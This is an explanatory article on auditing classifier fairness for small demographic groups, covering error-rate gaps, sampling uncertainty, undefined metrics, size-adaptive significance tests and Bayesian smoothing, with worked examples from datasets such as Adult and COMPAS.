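# Fairness of classifiers when some demographic groups have little data

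## Groups, error rates and the two places where data run short

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will probably repay and those who will not. Developers fit it to past cases with known outcomes (the training data), then count its mistakes on other known cases that they kept back (the test data). Research on algorithmic fairness compares those mistakes between groups of people who share a sex, a race, an age band or some combination of these. When one group supplies few cases, the classifier may make more errors on that group, and the measured difference between groups may also be largely due to chance.

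Income prediction is the field's standard example. The Adult dataset, which comes from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau, describes 48,842 people by features such as age, education, occupation and working hours, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Researchers usually drop the incomplete rows, which leaves 45,222. *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that 38,903 of these people are White and 435 fall under "Amer-Indian-Eskimo", the label on the dataset's page at the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Among the White respondents, 10,207 earn more than $50,000, compared with 53 of the 435. A developer who holds out a random tenth of the rows for testing can expect about 44 people from the small group, including about five high earners, which is too few to measure reliably how well the classifier recognises high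 earners in this group.

Many studies don't report a small group's error rate because they merge the group with others. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) merges one group into "Other" because it has so few entries, and Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, note that researchers typically reduce race in the Adult dataset to white and non-white. Readers can't work out the small group's error rate from the merged category's rate.

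### Error rates and gaps

For a yes-or-no prediction, every test case falls into one of four cells, which together form the confusion matrix. In the income example, a true positive (TP) is a high earner whom the classifier recognises and a false negative (FN) is a high earner whom it misses. A false positive (FP) is a low earner whom it takes for a high earner, and a true negative (TN) is a low earner whom it classifies correctly. Two rates follow:

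- true positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the group. The three gaps that recur in this literature compare groups a and b:

- demographic parity gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), the difference in the share of people who receive a positive prediction
- equal opportunity gap: TPR of a − TPR of b
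- equalised odds gap: the larger of |TPR of a − TPR of b| and |FPR of a − FPR of b|

Papers calculate the gap between groups differently. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sign of the difference, so a positive value means the historically advantaged group fares better. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) uses the absolute difference and applies it to any error rate, which is the general notion of an error gap. For the equalised odds gap, Le Quy and colleagues add the two differences instead of taking the larger, so their values range from 0 to 2 and are not directly comparable with most others.

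An invented test set shows the arithmetic:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 50 | |
| True positives | 200 | 6 | |
| False negatives | 50 | 4 | |
| False positives | 75 | 2 | |
| True negatives | 675 | 38 | |
| Share predicted positive | 0.275 | 0.160 | 0.115 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The demographic parity gap is 0.115, and the equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps are both 0.20. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would miss these gaps, because the classifier errs on 12.5% of group A and 12% of group B. The table also shows that the figures for group B are sensitive to single cases. If the classifier had recognised one more of group B's ten positives, the equal opportunity gap would have halved, whereas one more in group A would have changed it by 0.004.

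Overall accuracy misleads in the real data too. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) report in *Retiring Adult* that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, classifies 85% of all respondents in Adult correctly, but 91.4% of Black respondents and 92.7% of women. Accuracy is higher for these groups because $50,000 was at the 88th percentile of income for Black Americans and the 89th for women in 1994, so "no" was nearly always the correct answer to whether someone earned more than that. A program that answered "no" for everybody would be correct for 88% of the 435 American Indian respondents but would identify none of the high earners.

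### Too few rows to learn from, too few to measure with

A shortage of training rows affects the classifier itself. Fitting usually minimises the total error over all rows, so a group's influence is proportional to its size; as *Conscientious Classification* (2019) puts it, the better represented groups dominate the learning algorithm. In the Adult dataset, ten extra percentage points of error on the 435 American Indian rows add about 44 mistakes, which an improvement of 0.11 points on the White rows would offset. Few rows also make the predictions for a group unstable, since another sample of the same size could have produced quite different ones. The errors may also fall mostly in one direction. O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, observed that models tend to predict high incomes less often than they occur, more so for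 women than for men, and traced the pattern to inference from small samples.

A shortage of test data makes the measured error rates less certain but doesn't change the classifier. Suppose a hospital buys a model that its vendor fitted to a million patients, including tens of thousands from some minority, and tests it on its own thirty patients from that minority. The model may be excellent for them, but thirty patients are too few to establish that. Sometimes a rate is undefined. The Adult dataset has 14 American Indian women who earn more than $50,000, and if a random tenth of the data is set aside for testing, between a fifth and a quarter of such test sets contain none of them, which makes their true positive rate zero divided by zero. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, show that handling such undefined cases carelessly makes an evaluation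 misleading, and that several common metrics have a bias that depends on group size even when they are defined. Because small test sets make metrics unreliable, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, recommend quantifying a metric's uncertainty before calling a model fair or unfair.

To isolate the effect of scarce training data, Ceccon and colleagues deleted members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, left the test data alone and measured the equal opportunity gap. For sex in the Adult dataset, logistic regression had a gap of 0.08 with all women present, 0.09 with 80% of them deleted and 0.21 with none left. The gap grew significantly in only two of the eight combinations of dataset and attribute tested, this one and a collection of chest X-rays. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the literature overemphasises underrepresentation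 in training data.

That conclusion needs some care, because deleting 80% of the women in Adult still leaves about 2,350, which is plenty for a linear model, so the middle of the experiment hardly tests scarcity. Deleting the whole group is a better test. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and on an employment task from census data, the gap stayed the same with no rows from the group, presumably because the pattern in the other group's rows fitted the absent group about as well as its own rows would have. In German Credit, a table of 1,000 borrowers, the test set is so small that any harm to young borrowers could easily have gone undetected. The gap between older and younger borrowers was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.13 over ten repetitions. A test set of one-tenth of the data holds only about eleven young borrowers with good credit, so each one moves the group's true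 positive rate by nine points.

In most studies, the amounts of training and test data vary together. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) examined an occupation classifier on samples of 10,000 to 120,000 observations. In the smallest samples, the gender gap in the true positive rate for surgeons sometimes changed sign. But the test set had only 41 predicted surgeons with the smallest sample, compared with 903 with the largest, so the sign changes could come from the classifier, the measurement or both.

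### Small populations, skewed samples and wrong labels

A group can have few rows because few such people exist. The survey behind Adult aimed to represent the US population, and about 1% of the cleaned rows are American Indian. A group can also have few rows because the collection underrepresents it. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took about 45% of its images from the United States and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that a group making up 5% of the population will probably get a less robust model even from a proportional sample. The term "undersampled group" covers both situations here, but they call for different remedies. Proportional sampling repairs a skewed collection but does little for a truly small group. Unless the collectors deliberately sought out American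 Indian respondents, getting ten times as many would require some 450,000 rows in all. The group's row count is what ultimately matters, and a group of 1% has 16,000 rows in a dataset of 1.6 million people.

Neither remedy helps when the labels are wrong. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical engineers who each collect more data on women. The first has a smile detector that misses too many smiling women, and the extra photographs reduce the problem. The second trains a model to predict job candidates' suitability, using ratings that people gave earlier candidates as labels. Adding many more women changes nothing, because the ratings disadvantage women in the new data too.

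Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult's training data as low earners, which raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as deleting every woman did. When they relabelled all the high-earning women, the gap reached 0.55. In six of the eight combinations with the milder relabelling, keeping the disadvantaged group in the training data gave a larger gap than leaving it out, although most of those differences were smaller than their standard deviations.

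Some real datasets have misleading or missing labels. COMPAS is supposed to record who reoffended, but Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that its labels record who was arrested again, which depends on where the police patrol. German Credit has no labels for applicants the bank did not consider creditworthy, because it never lent to them and nobody knows how they would have repaid. More data from the same police force or bank would make estimates more precise but leave these faults in place.

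### Overfitting, regularisation and priors

Overfitting means that a model learns accidents of its training sample along with the real pattern. If a training set contains five American Indian high earners and all five happen to work for the government, a flexible model can learn the rule that high earners in this group are government employees. The rule fits the training data perfectly but is useless for new data. Such a coincidence would almost never occur among thousands of White high earners, so the same model can overfit one group and fit another well.

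Regularisation restrains a model so that it follows its training data less closely. In the common form known as L2 regularisation, the developer minimises

training error + λ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²),

where the w are the model's coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A coefficient can now grow large only if it reduces the training error by enough to pay for itself, and five coincidental cases seldom do. The price is that a real peculiarity of a small group may not pay for itself either. Chen and colleagues, who split a group's error into bias, variance and noise, warn that standard regularisation is not guaranteed to improve fairness or even to preserve it.

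A prior is the probability assigned to each possible answer before the data are used. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a set of coefficients is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data given those coefficients. L2 regularisation is a special case. If the prior for each coefficient is a normal distribution around zero with variance τ², and the training error is the negative log-likelihood, then the most probable coefficients are those that minimise the penalised error with λ = 1/(2τ²). The fewer rows there are, the more the answer depends on the prior. For a small group, this could reduce overfitting to coincidences in its data, or it could impose a pattern that holds only for everyone else. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) discuss TabPFN, a network that approximates Bayesian inference after training on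 millions of synthetic tables. They suggest that this kind of inference may guard against overfitting to undersampled data and so improve fairness when data are few. At that point in the paper, the suggestion is a reason to run the test rather than a finding.

### The recurring datasets

The same few tables appear in most of the experiments. Where cleaning changes the size, the smaller number is the cleaned version.

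| Dataset | Rows | Prediction | Usual sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 / 45,222 | income above $50,000 | sex, race, age |
| COMPAS | 7,214 / 6,172 | new offence within two years | race, sex |
| German Credit | 1,000 | good or bad credit risk | age, sex |
| Heart | 303 / 297 | heart disease | age, sex |
| Law | 20,798 | passing the bar exam | race, sex |
| Bank | 45,211 | client takes a term deposit | age, marital status |
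| American Community Survey (five tasks) | 620,937 to 3,236,107 | income, public health insurance, change of address, employment, commuting time | race, sex, age |

Studies that report a sex gap on German Credit do not actually measure one, because, as Fabris and colleagues explain, one code in the data covers both single men and women who are or were married. The "Bank" data of Liu and colleagues are a different table from the one listed here, with 5,000 rows and with education and family as the sensitive attributes. Ding and colleagues built the American Community Survey tasks to replace Adult; the row counts listed here are for the 2018 survey. These tasks are large enough that researchers can train on a few hundred rows and still test on a very large number, which lets them separate the effects of too little training data from those of too little test data.

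When researchers cross several attributes, some subgroups in the older datasets quickly become very small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) trained on 4,522 rows of Adult and audited about 228 overlapping subgroups, which works out at 20 training rows and five high earners for each. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) lists subgroups of ten people in Adult, six in COMPAS and two in German Credit.

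## How few test examples distort a measured gap

A true positive rate is a proportion, so the ordinary statistics of proportions determine how far chance can move it. Suppose a classifier recognises each actual positive in a group with probability p, and the test data contain m actual positives from that group. The number of true positives then follows a binomial distribution with variance mp(1 − p). The measured rate is that number divided by m, which divides the variance by m²:

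variance of the measured rate = mp(1 − p) / m² = p(1 − p) / m

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / m )

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Only actual positives count towards m, so a group of 1,000 people gives no better an estimate than a group of 25 if each has 20 positives. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audits for medical risk models, therefore treats the number of positives in the smaller group as the effective sample size for the equalised odds gap. The standard error of a false positive rate depends in the same way on the number of actual negatives, and that of the share predicted positive depends on the total number of people in the group.

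Take a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups, tested on 400 positives from group A and 20 from group B:

- group A: √(0.16 / 400) = 0.02
- group B: √(0.16 / 20) = 0.09
- gap: √(0.02² + 0.09²) = 0.09

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, or about 0.18 here, so a measured gap of 0.15 in either direction would be unremarkable even though the true gap is zero. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from group B. Testing on millions of people from group A would narrow the interval only from ±0.180 to ±0.175, while quadrupling group B's positives would nearly halve it. In the previous section's invented test set, where group B had ten positives, the equal opportunity gap of 0.20 has a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.51.

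The formula assumes that the classifier is fixed and that people are sampled independently. It doesn't include the variation that comes from retraining the classifier on another sample.

### Absolute gaps and largest gaps

Over many test sets, a signed gap averages out to the true value because chance errors in opposite directions cancel. An absolute gap can't be negative, so even when the true gap is zero, its expected value is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s, where s is the standard error of the signed gap. In the example this comes to 0.07. An auditor who allows gaps of up to 0.1 would fail this classifier on about 28% of test sets, even though it treats the groups equally. Repeating the test and averaging the absolute gaps doesn't help, because gaps of −0.1 and +0.1 then average to 0.1 instead of cancelling.

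The inflation grows with the number of groups when an audit reports the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Among ten equally large groups with the same true rate, that difference is about three standard errors on average. The table gives the expected difference when every group's true positive rate is 0.8.

| Groups compared | 20 positives in each | 400 positives in each |
|---|---|---|
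| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

All of these figures should be zero. They also make comparisons between attributes unreliable, because a classifier audited on twenty age-by-race groups will look worse than the same classifier audited on two sexes, even if it treats everyone alike.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries, among them the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates, the average absolute deviation from the mean, and the variance across groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 equal groups, and every summary overstated the true disparity, by more as the groups became smaller and more numerous. For the variance they could state the excess exactly:

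expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

The correction therefore subtracts an estimate of the last term. Statisticians have used it since the 1950s, and it is common in meta-analysis, where researchers need to know how much the results of separate studies really differ.

A confidence interval for the corrected variance is harder to calculate. Auditors often use the bootstrap, which draws new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and recalculates the metric on each. But the original rates already contain chance error, and resampling adds nearly the same amount again. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true rates. In 1,000 runs, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after one correction was subtracted. Intervals corrected for both rounds of sampling contained it over 99%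 of the time. In simulations where the groups did differ, the doubly corrected intervals contained the true variance 93 to 95% of the time, compared with 10 to 15% for the uncorrected ones.

They then trained a decision-tree model on the Adult data and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, but the doubly corrected intervals included it. The uncorrected result is weak evidence of a disparity, because a variance can't be negative and an uncorrected interval will exclude zero almost regardless of what the classifier does.

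Small samples inflate some metrics even for a single group. Calibration error measures how far predicted risks lie from observed frequencies, and Petersen and colleagues show that its standard versions give higher values in smaller groups when the predictions are equally good. Comparing a minority with a majority on such a metric can therefore produce a gap caused only by the difference in size. Petersen and colleagues propose a less biased version, and they advise auditors to report each group's rate with its own interval instead of a single difference or ratio. Two 95% intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

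### Rates that jump or can't be calculated

The standard error describes a smooth spread, but a small group's measured rate can take only a few values. With five positive examples, the true positive rate must be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If the other group's rate is 0.9, the measured gap must be at least 0.1.

One additional person can also change the odds of passing an audit considerably. Suppose the auditor requires a measured true positive rate of at least 0.8 and the true rate is exactly 0.8. With four positives the classifier must recognise all four, which happens 41% of the time. With five it may miss one, and the chance of passing rises to 74%. With six it may still miss only one, and the chance falls back to 66%. Briscoe and colleagues call this behaviour jaggedness. They trace it to the limited number of confusion matrices that a small group can produce. For n people, the number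 of ways to fill the four cells is

(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) / 6

which is 56 for five people, 286 for ten and 176,851 for a hundred. As the possible matrices multiply, the possible scores fill in and the jumps fade.

Some of these matrices leave a metric undefined. If the group has no positives, and so no true positive rate, its n people are divided between false positives and true negatives, and there are n + 1 ways to do that. Briscoe and colleagues carry out similar counts for 21 metrics. Some of their results:

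| Metric | Undefined matrices | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy; share predicted positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F₁ score, simplified formula | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True positive rate; false positive rate; precision | n + 1 | 11 | 101 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 4n | 40 | 400 |
| F₁ score, original formula | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 66 | 5,151 |
| All possible matrices | (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 | 286 | 176,851 |

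Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, the F₁ score is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, and the Matthews coefficient is the correlation between predictions and labels. The two F₁ rows cover two formulas for the same metric. The original formula divides by precision and by the true positive rate, so it is undefined whenever there are no true positives. The simplified formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), gives zero in nearly all of those cases. A group's F₁ score can therefore be zero in one software package and undefined in another.

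These counts understate the problem when positives are rare, because they give every matrix equal weight. Only 11 of the 286 matrices for ten people, or 4%, lack a true positive rate. But 12% of the American Indian respondents in Adult are high earners, so a random sample of ten would include no high earner about 27% of the time. How the auditor handles the missing rate matters more than the formula. Entering zero creates a very large gap, while Lum and colleagues warn that dropping the group from the audit may further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

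To judge a small group's score, Briscoe and colleagues propose the MATCH test (Metric Alignment Trial for Checking Homogeneity). It asks how often a group of the same size would score this low or lower if the classifier performed on it exactly as on a reference group. For accuracy and similar metrics, the answer is a sum of binomial probabilities. In their example the reference accuracy is 0.75 and a group of 100 people scores 0.80. The expected number of correct predictions is 75, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 4.33. The observed number is 80, and adding half a case to allow for whole numbers gives

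z = (80.5 − 75) / 4.33 = 1.27

so the score is higher than about 90% of the outcomes to be expected from chance alone. That is not very unusual. The same score in a group of 20 would be at about the 77th percentile, and in a group of 1,000 it would be above the 99.9th.

For the true positive rate, the calculation has two stages because the number of positives in the group also varies by chance. For each possible number of positives, the test calculates the probability of a rate at or below the observed one. It then sums these probabilities, weighting each by the probability of that number of positives. One weakness is that the test treats the reference group's rates as exactly known. Briscoe and colleagues found noticeable distortion when the reference group had fewer than 50 people, and they leave its uncertainty to future work.

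### Gaps that change direction

The experiment with occupational biographies from the previous section shows roughly how large these effects are in practice. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* drew 50 samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies) from a collection of about 400,000. For each sample, it trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to predict which of 28 occupations a person had, and tested it on the 30% of the sample held back from training. Every sample had the same proportion of men and women in each occupation as the full collection.

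For surgeons, the true positive rate was usually lower for women. For physicians, the demographic parity gap also changed direction, mostly favouring women but sometimes men. A company with only one sample of 10,000 biographies could have concluded that the classifier favoured women or that it favoured men.

The standard error explains much of this. A sample of 10,000 biographies contains 51 female surgeons, and about 15 of them are in the test set, along with nearly 90 male surgeons. The classifier correctly identified about 30 of these surgeons, men and women together, so the true positive rate was near 0.3 and the standard error of the gap is about 0.13. With a standard error that large, a true gap of 0.1 would appear with the wrong sign in roughly one sample in five, even if all 50 classifiers were identical, which they were not. At 120,000 biographies, the test set contains about 185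 female surgeons, and the standard error of their true positive rate falls below 0.04.

The paper reports variances of about 0.1 for the gap in true positive rates, 0.2 for the gap in precision and 0.01 for the demographic parity gap. (The first two are probably standard deviations, because a variance of 0.1 would be several times what 15 positives can produce.) It recommends the demographic parity gap for small samples because this gap was the most stable. That advice is doubtful, because in the smallest samples the classifier predicted "surgeon" for only 1.4% of the test biographies, and the difference between such small shares can't vary much in absolute terms. A spread of 0.01 is still large relative to a share of 1.4%. The demographic parity gap also ignores whether the predictions are correct, so it measures something different from the other two gaps. The paper acknowledges that choosing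 a metric by sample size may be inappropriate when the metrics mean different things.

### Fixed thresholds and tests that adapt to size

Many audits compare the measured gap with a fixed limit. The best known is the four-fifths (80%) rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The limit is the same for 20 applicants as for 20,000. If an employer selects 30% of a large group, and each of 20 applicants from a small group also has a 30% chance of selection, the small group's rate will fall below the 24% limit about one time in four. Two groups of 10,000 applicants with selection rates of 30% and 26% would pass, although the difference is more than six standard errors. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) attributes both false alarms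 in small groups and missed disparities in large ones to treating an estimate as exact.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace the limit with a test. They calculate the difference between a group's rate and everyone else's, put a 95% interval around it, and report a violation only if the interval excludes zero. If both the group and everyone else include at least 30 people predicted positive and 30 predicted negative, a normal approximation like the one above (a Wald test) is good enough for the interval. Otherwise they use a Bayesian interval.

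Ferrara and colleagues switch methods for very small groups because the normal approximation fails badly there. One subgroup of Adult had two people in the test data, both predicted to have low incomes. The measured rate is 0, so p(1 − p) is also 0, and the formula implies that the rate is known perfectly. The resulting interval for the demographic parity gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which looks like a precise and highly significant disparity. Bootstrapping gave the same interval, since every resample of two identical cases is the same. The Bayesian interval, from −0.19 to 0.49, reflected how little can be learned from two people. The exact switching point matters less. When they varied it on Adult, the number of reported violations across all groups and test sets fell from 1,159 with a minimum of one to 1,098 with a minimum of ten, and then hardly changed.

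Across 20 random splits of the COMPAS data, a fixed limit of 0.1 on the demographic parity gap flagged one small subgroup in about half the splits, while the size-adaptive test detected no violation in any of them. In a large subgroup of the Adult data, the test detected a violation even though the gap was below the fixed limit. The intervals for equal opportunity were consistently wider than those for demographic parity because they use only examples with positive labels.

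The method also shows when a group is too small for an audit to be useful. If a classifier rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can detect a disadvantage. In a smaller group, even the rejection of every member could be due to chance. If the overall rejection rate is 50%, nine rejections among ten people are enough. Ferrara and colleagues call group sizes below these minimums the "no-power" zone.

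Testing many groups, like looking for the largest gap among them, can turn up differences that are due to chance. At the 5% level, an audit of 40 groups that the classifier treats identically will flag two on average. Roy and colleagues tested 15 attributes for each of 16 simulated diseases, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant.

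A yes-or-no test discards the size of the gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* keeps some of that information by scoring each group on the distance between zero and the nearer end of its interval. A gap of 0.20 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.38 scores 0.02, and a gap whose interval includes zero scores 0. The paper then ranks classifiers by their average score over all groups, but dividing people into many tiny groups lowers this average, because a group too small for its interval to exclude zero gets a score of 0.

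Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, turn the question round and measure bias by the number of people needed to detect it. The fewer people a test would need, the more biased the classifier. For error rates e₁ and e₂ in two equally large groups, they use the standard approximation

N = ½ · ( (z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √e₁ − arcsin √e₂) )²

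where z_α and z_β depend on the chosen significance level and on the power, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. With 5% significance and 90% power, error rates of 20% and 30% require 319 people per group, 10% and 20% require 213, and 0% and 10% only 42. All three pairs differ by ten points, so a fixed limit treats them alike. The measure can rank classifiers in a new order, too. Among five face recognition systems tested on Asian women and men, the one with true positive rates of 65% and 80% was the most biased by the difference between its error rates, the least biased by their ratio, and the second least biased by N.

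When used for planning, the formula can require more data than exists. Reliably detecting a gap between true positive rates of 0.8 and 0.7 (error rates of 20% and 30%) takes 319 positives from each group, but the whole Adult dataset contains only 53 American Indian high earners. When used as a measure of bias, the formula doesn't account for small samples, because Ivrissimtzis and colleagues take the error rates as given. A classifier with no gap should have an infinite N, but with 20 positives in one group, the typical chance gap of 0.07 would give it an N of roughly 600.

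### What a non-significant result leaves open

A confidence interval that includes zero can also include large gaps. In the example with 400 and 20 positives, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 0.15, which would be serious in a hospital. If the true rates were 0.8 and 0.7, the test would detect the difference only about one time in six. An interval shows that a gap is small only if all of it lies within the acceptable range. For a range of ±0.05, group B would need about 640 positives, and even then the interval would fit only if the measured gap were almost exactly zero.

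Roy and colleagues list three reasons an audit might find no disparity: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The result looks the same in each case. In their simulated patient data, where they had planted disparities, the size of an attribute's gap correlated only moderately with how often the gap was statistically significant (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could have detected for that attribute raised the correlation to 0.78. Significance therefore depended substantially on how many patients the audit had, as well as on how unequally the model treated them.

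Petersen and colleagues found the same limit in real data. They tested a model of reoffending on about 930 young people from Catalonia. Even though they left out every group with fewer than 100 members, the intervals were too wide to say reliably whether the model was fair. They also used a Danish-led study of depression risk, with about 160,000 people in the test data and at least 2,000 in each group. There they found clear differences between groups in how well the model separated people with and without a diagnosis.

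A verdict can also change for trivial reasons when the measured gap is near the limit. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models, records and decision thresholds the same and varied the numerical precision of the calculations. Some configurations also rounded the models' weights. Among the smaller models, the reduced-precision configurations reversed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose sampling interval contained the limit, and none of the other 43. In an employment audit by sex with a limit of 0.05, a change in precision moved one larger language model's demographic parity gap from 0.057 to 0.042, turning a fail into a pass. That audit covered 20,000 records, so a large test set doesn't protect a verdict when the gap is close to the limit.

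Significance has the opposite weakness in very large groups, where a gap of half a percentage point can be significant but harmless. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that whether to correct a model, keep monitoring it, collect more data or do nothing depends not just on the interval but also on whether the group was large enough and how the model will be used. For a small group with a wide interval, often only more test data can show whether the gap is real. A correction based on 20 positives may be a response to noise, and doing nothing assumes that the model treats the group fairly when nobody has been able to check.

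## Bayesian estimates of a small group's error rate

A raw error rate uses only the group's own test cases, so it is unreliable when there are few of them. A Bayesian estimate combines those cases with a prior, which may come from earlier audits, other groups or convention. Using this estimate does not change the classifier itself.

### Updating a Beta prior

Suppose a classifier is right about each member of a group with an unknown probability θ, and that it is right about K of the N members in the test data. The usual prior for such a probability is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data:

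prior: θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

data: θ^K × (1 − θ)^(N − K)

posterior: θ^(α + K − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β + N − K − 1)

The posterior is again a Beta distribution, with parameters α + K and β + N − K. Updating therefore only means adding the correct predictions to α and the errors to β. The posterior mean is

(α + K) / (α + β + N)

which is a weighted average of the raw rate K/N and the prior mean α/(α + β). The raw rate has weight N and the prior has weight α + β, so the prior counts as much as α + β additional people. For a true positive rate, N is the number of actual positives and K the number that the classifier recognised.

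With α = β = 1 the prior is flat, so every value of θ is equally plausible beforehand. The posterior mean is then (K + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule applies whether K counts errors or correct predictions. A classifier that makes no errors has a raw error rate of zero, but its estimated error rate is 1/5 = 0.20 if it was tested on 3 people and 1/102, or about 0.01, if it was tested on 100. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the model and prior are right, runs from 0.01 to 0.60 for the 3 people and from 0.00 to 0.04 for the 100.

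A flat prior can create a gap in estimated accuracy between groups of different sizes, because it pulls the estimates for small groups closer to 0.5. If the true accuracy is 0.85 in both groups, the estimate averages 0.85 for a group of 1,000 and 0.71 for a group of three.

A well-chosen informative prior avoids this. Suppose the classifier classifies 12 of 20 people in the small group correctly, and its accuracy on other groups is usually about 0.80. An auditor might express this as a Beta(16, 4) prior, which has a mean of 0.80 and counts as much as data from 20 people. The posterior is Beta(28, 12), so the estimated accuracy moves from 0.60 to 28/40 = 0.70, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.83. A flat prior gives 0.59, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.78.

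Credible intervals also work well in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that when language models are tested on few questions, Bayesian intervals are much more reliable than bootstrap intervals or those based on the normal approximation. Some non-Bayesian methods designed for small samples also did well.

### Credible intervals for a gap

The size-adaptive test of Ferrara and colleagues, included in Ferrara's 2026 doctoral thesis, uses the Dirichlet distribution for small groups. This distribution extends the Beta to more than two categories. The demographic parity gap involves four categories: group members with a positive or a negative prediction, and everyone else with a positive or a negative prediction. The default prior adds one to each category's count. The test then draws many sets of four probabilities from the posterior, calculates the gap for each set,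 and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

Within the group, this is the same as a Beta update with a flat prior. The interval for the two people from Adult who were both predicted to have low incomes was so wide because the share predicted positive has a Beta(1, 3) posterior, whose central 95% runs from 0.01 to 0.71.

Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on how often members of each group had high incomes in the training data. A factor λ sets the strength of these priors. The table gives the 95% intervals for four subgroups in the Adult dataset.

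| People in the subgroup | Flat prior | Training-data prior, λ = 1 | Training-data prior, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.190 to 0.488 | −0.236 to 0.037 | −0.195 to 0.000 |
| 12 | −0.176 to 0.176 | −0.196 to 0.052 | −0.156 to 0.011 |
| 210 | −0.174 to −0.115 | −0.179 to −0.123 | −0.176 to −0.128 |
| 1,522 | −0.127 to −0.097 | −0.138 to −0.113 | −0.139 to −0.113 |

Changing the prior moves each end of the interval by less than 0.02 for the two larger subgroups, but for the subgroup of two, the strongest prior moves the interval to the threshold for reporting a violation, even though the test data still come from the same two people. This prior is also an odd choice for an audit because it is based on people's actual incomes, while the gap concerns the classifier's predictions, and an audit should not assume that the two agree.

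### Using everyone else as the prior

Briscoe and colleagues take the prior from the people outside the group, a method they call cross-prior smoothing. For each of the four cells of the confusion matrix, the smoothed share is

(C + λp′) / (n + λ)

where C is the group's count in that cell, n is the group's size, p′ is the cell's share among everyone else, and λ is the weight of the prior in people. With λ = 20 and an accuracy of 0.80 among everyone else, the method adds 16 correct predictions and 4 errors. That is the Beta(16, 4) prior of the worked example.

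Briscoe and colleagues tested smoothing on groups from COMPAS and a census income task that were large enough for their rates to be well established. They drew a million random subsamples of each size from 5 to 150 and compared the estimates with the rate in the whole group. Cross-prior smoothing reduced the mean squared error for all 15 metrics in all ten comparisons of a group with everyone else. Values of λ from 5 to 20 worked well, while values of 40 and above tended to do worse than 10. Adding one to every cell gave less accurate estimates of the share of actual positives than the raw counts did, but sometimes gave more accurate estimates of the true positive rate than cross-prior smoothing.

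They also examined a case in which the prior ought to fit badly, that of Black defendants in COMPAS.

| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Everyone else (the prior) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

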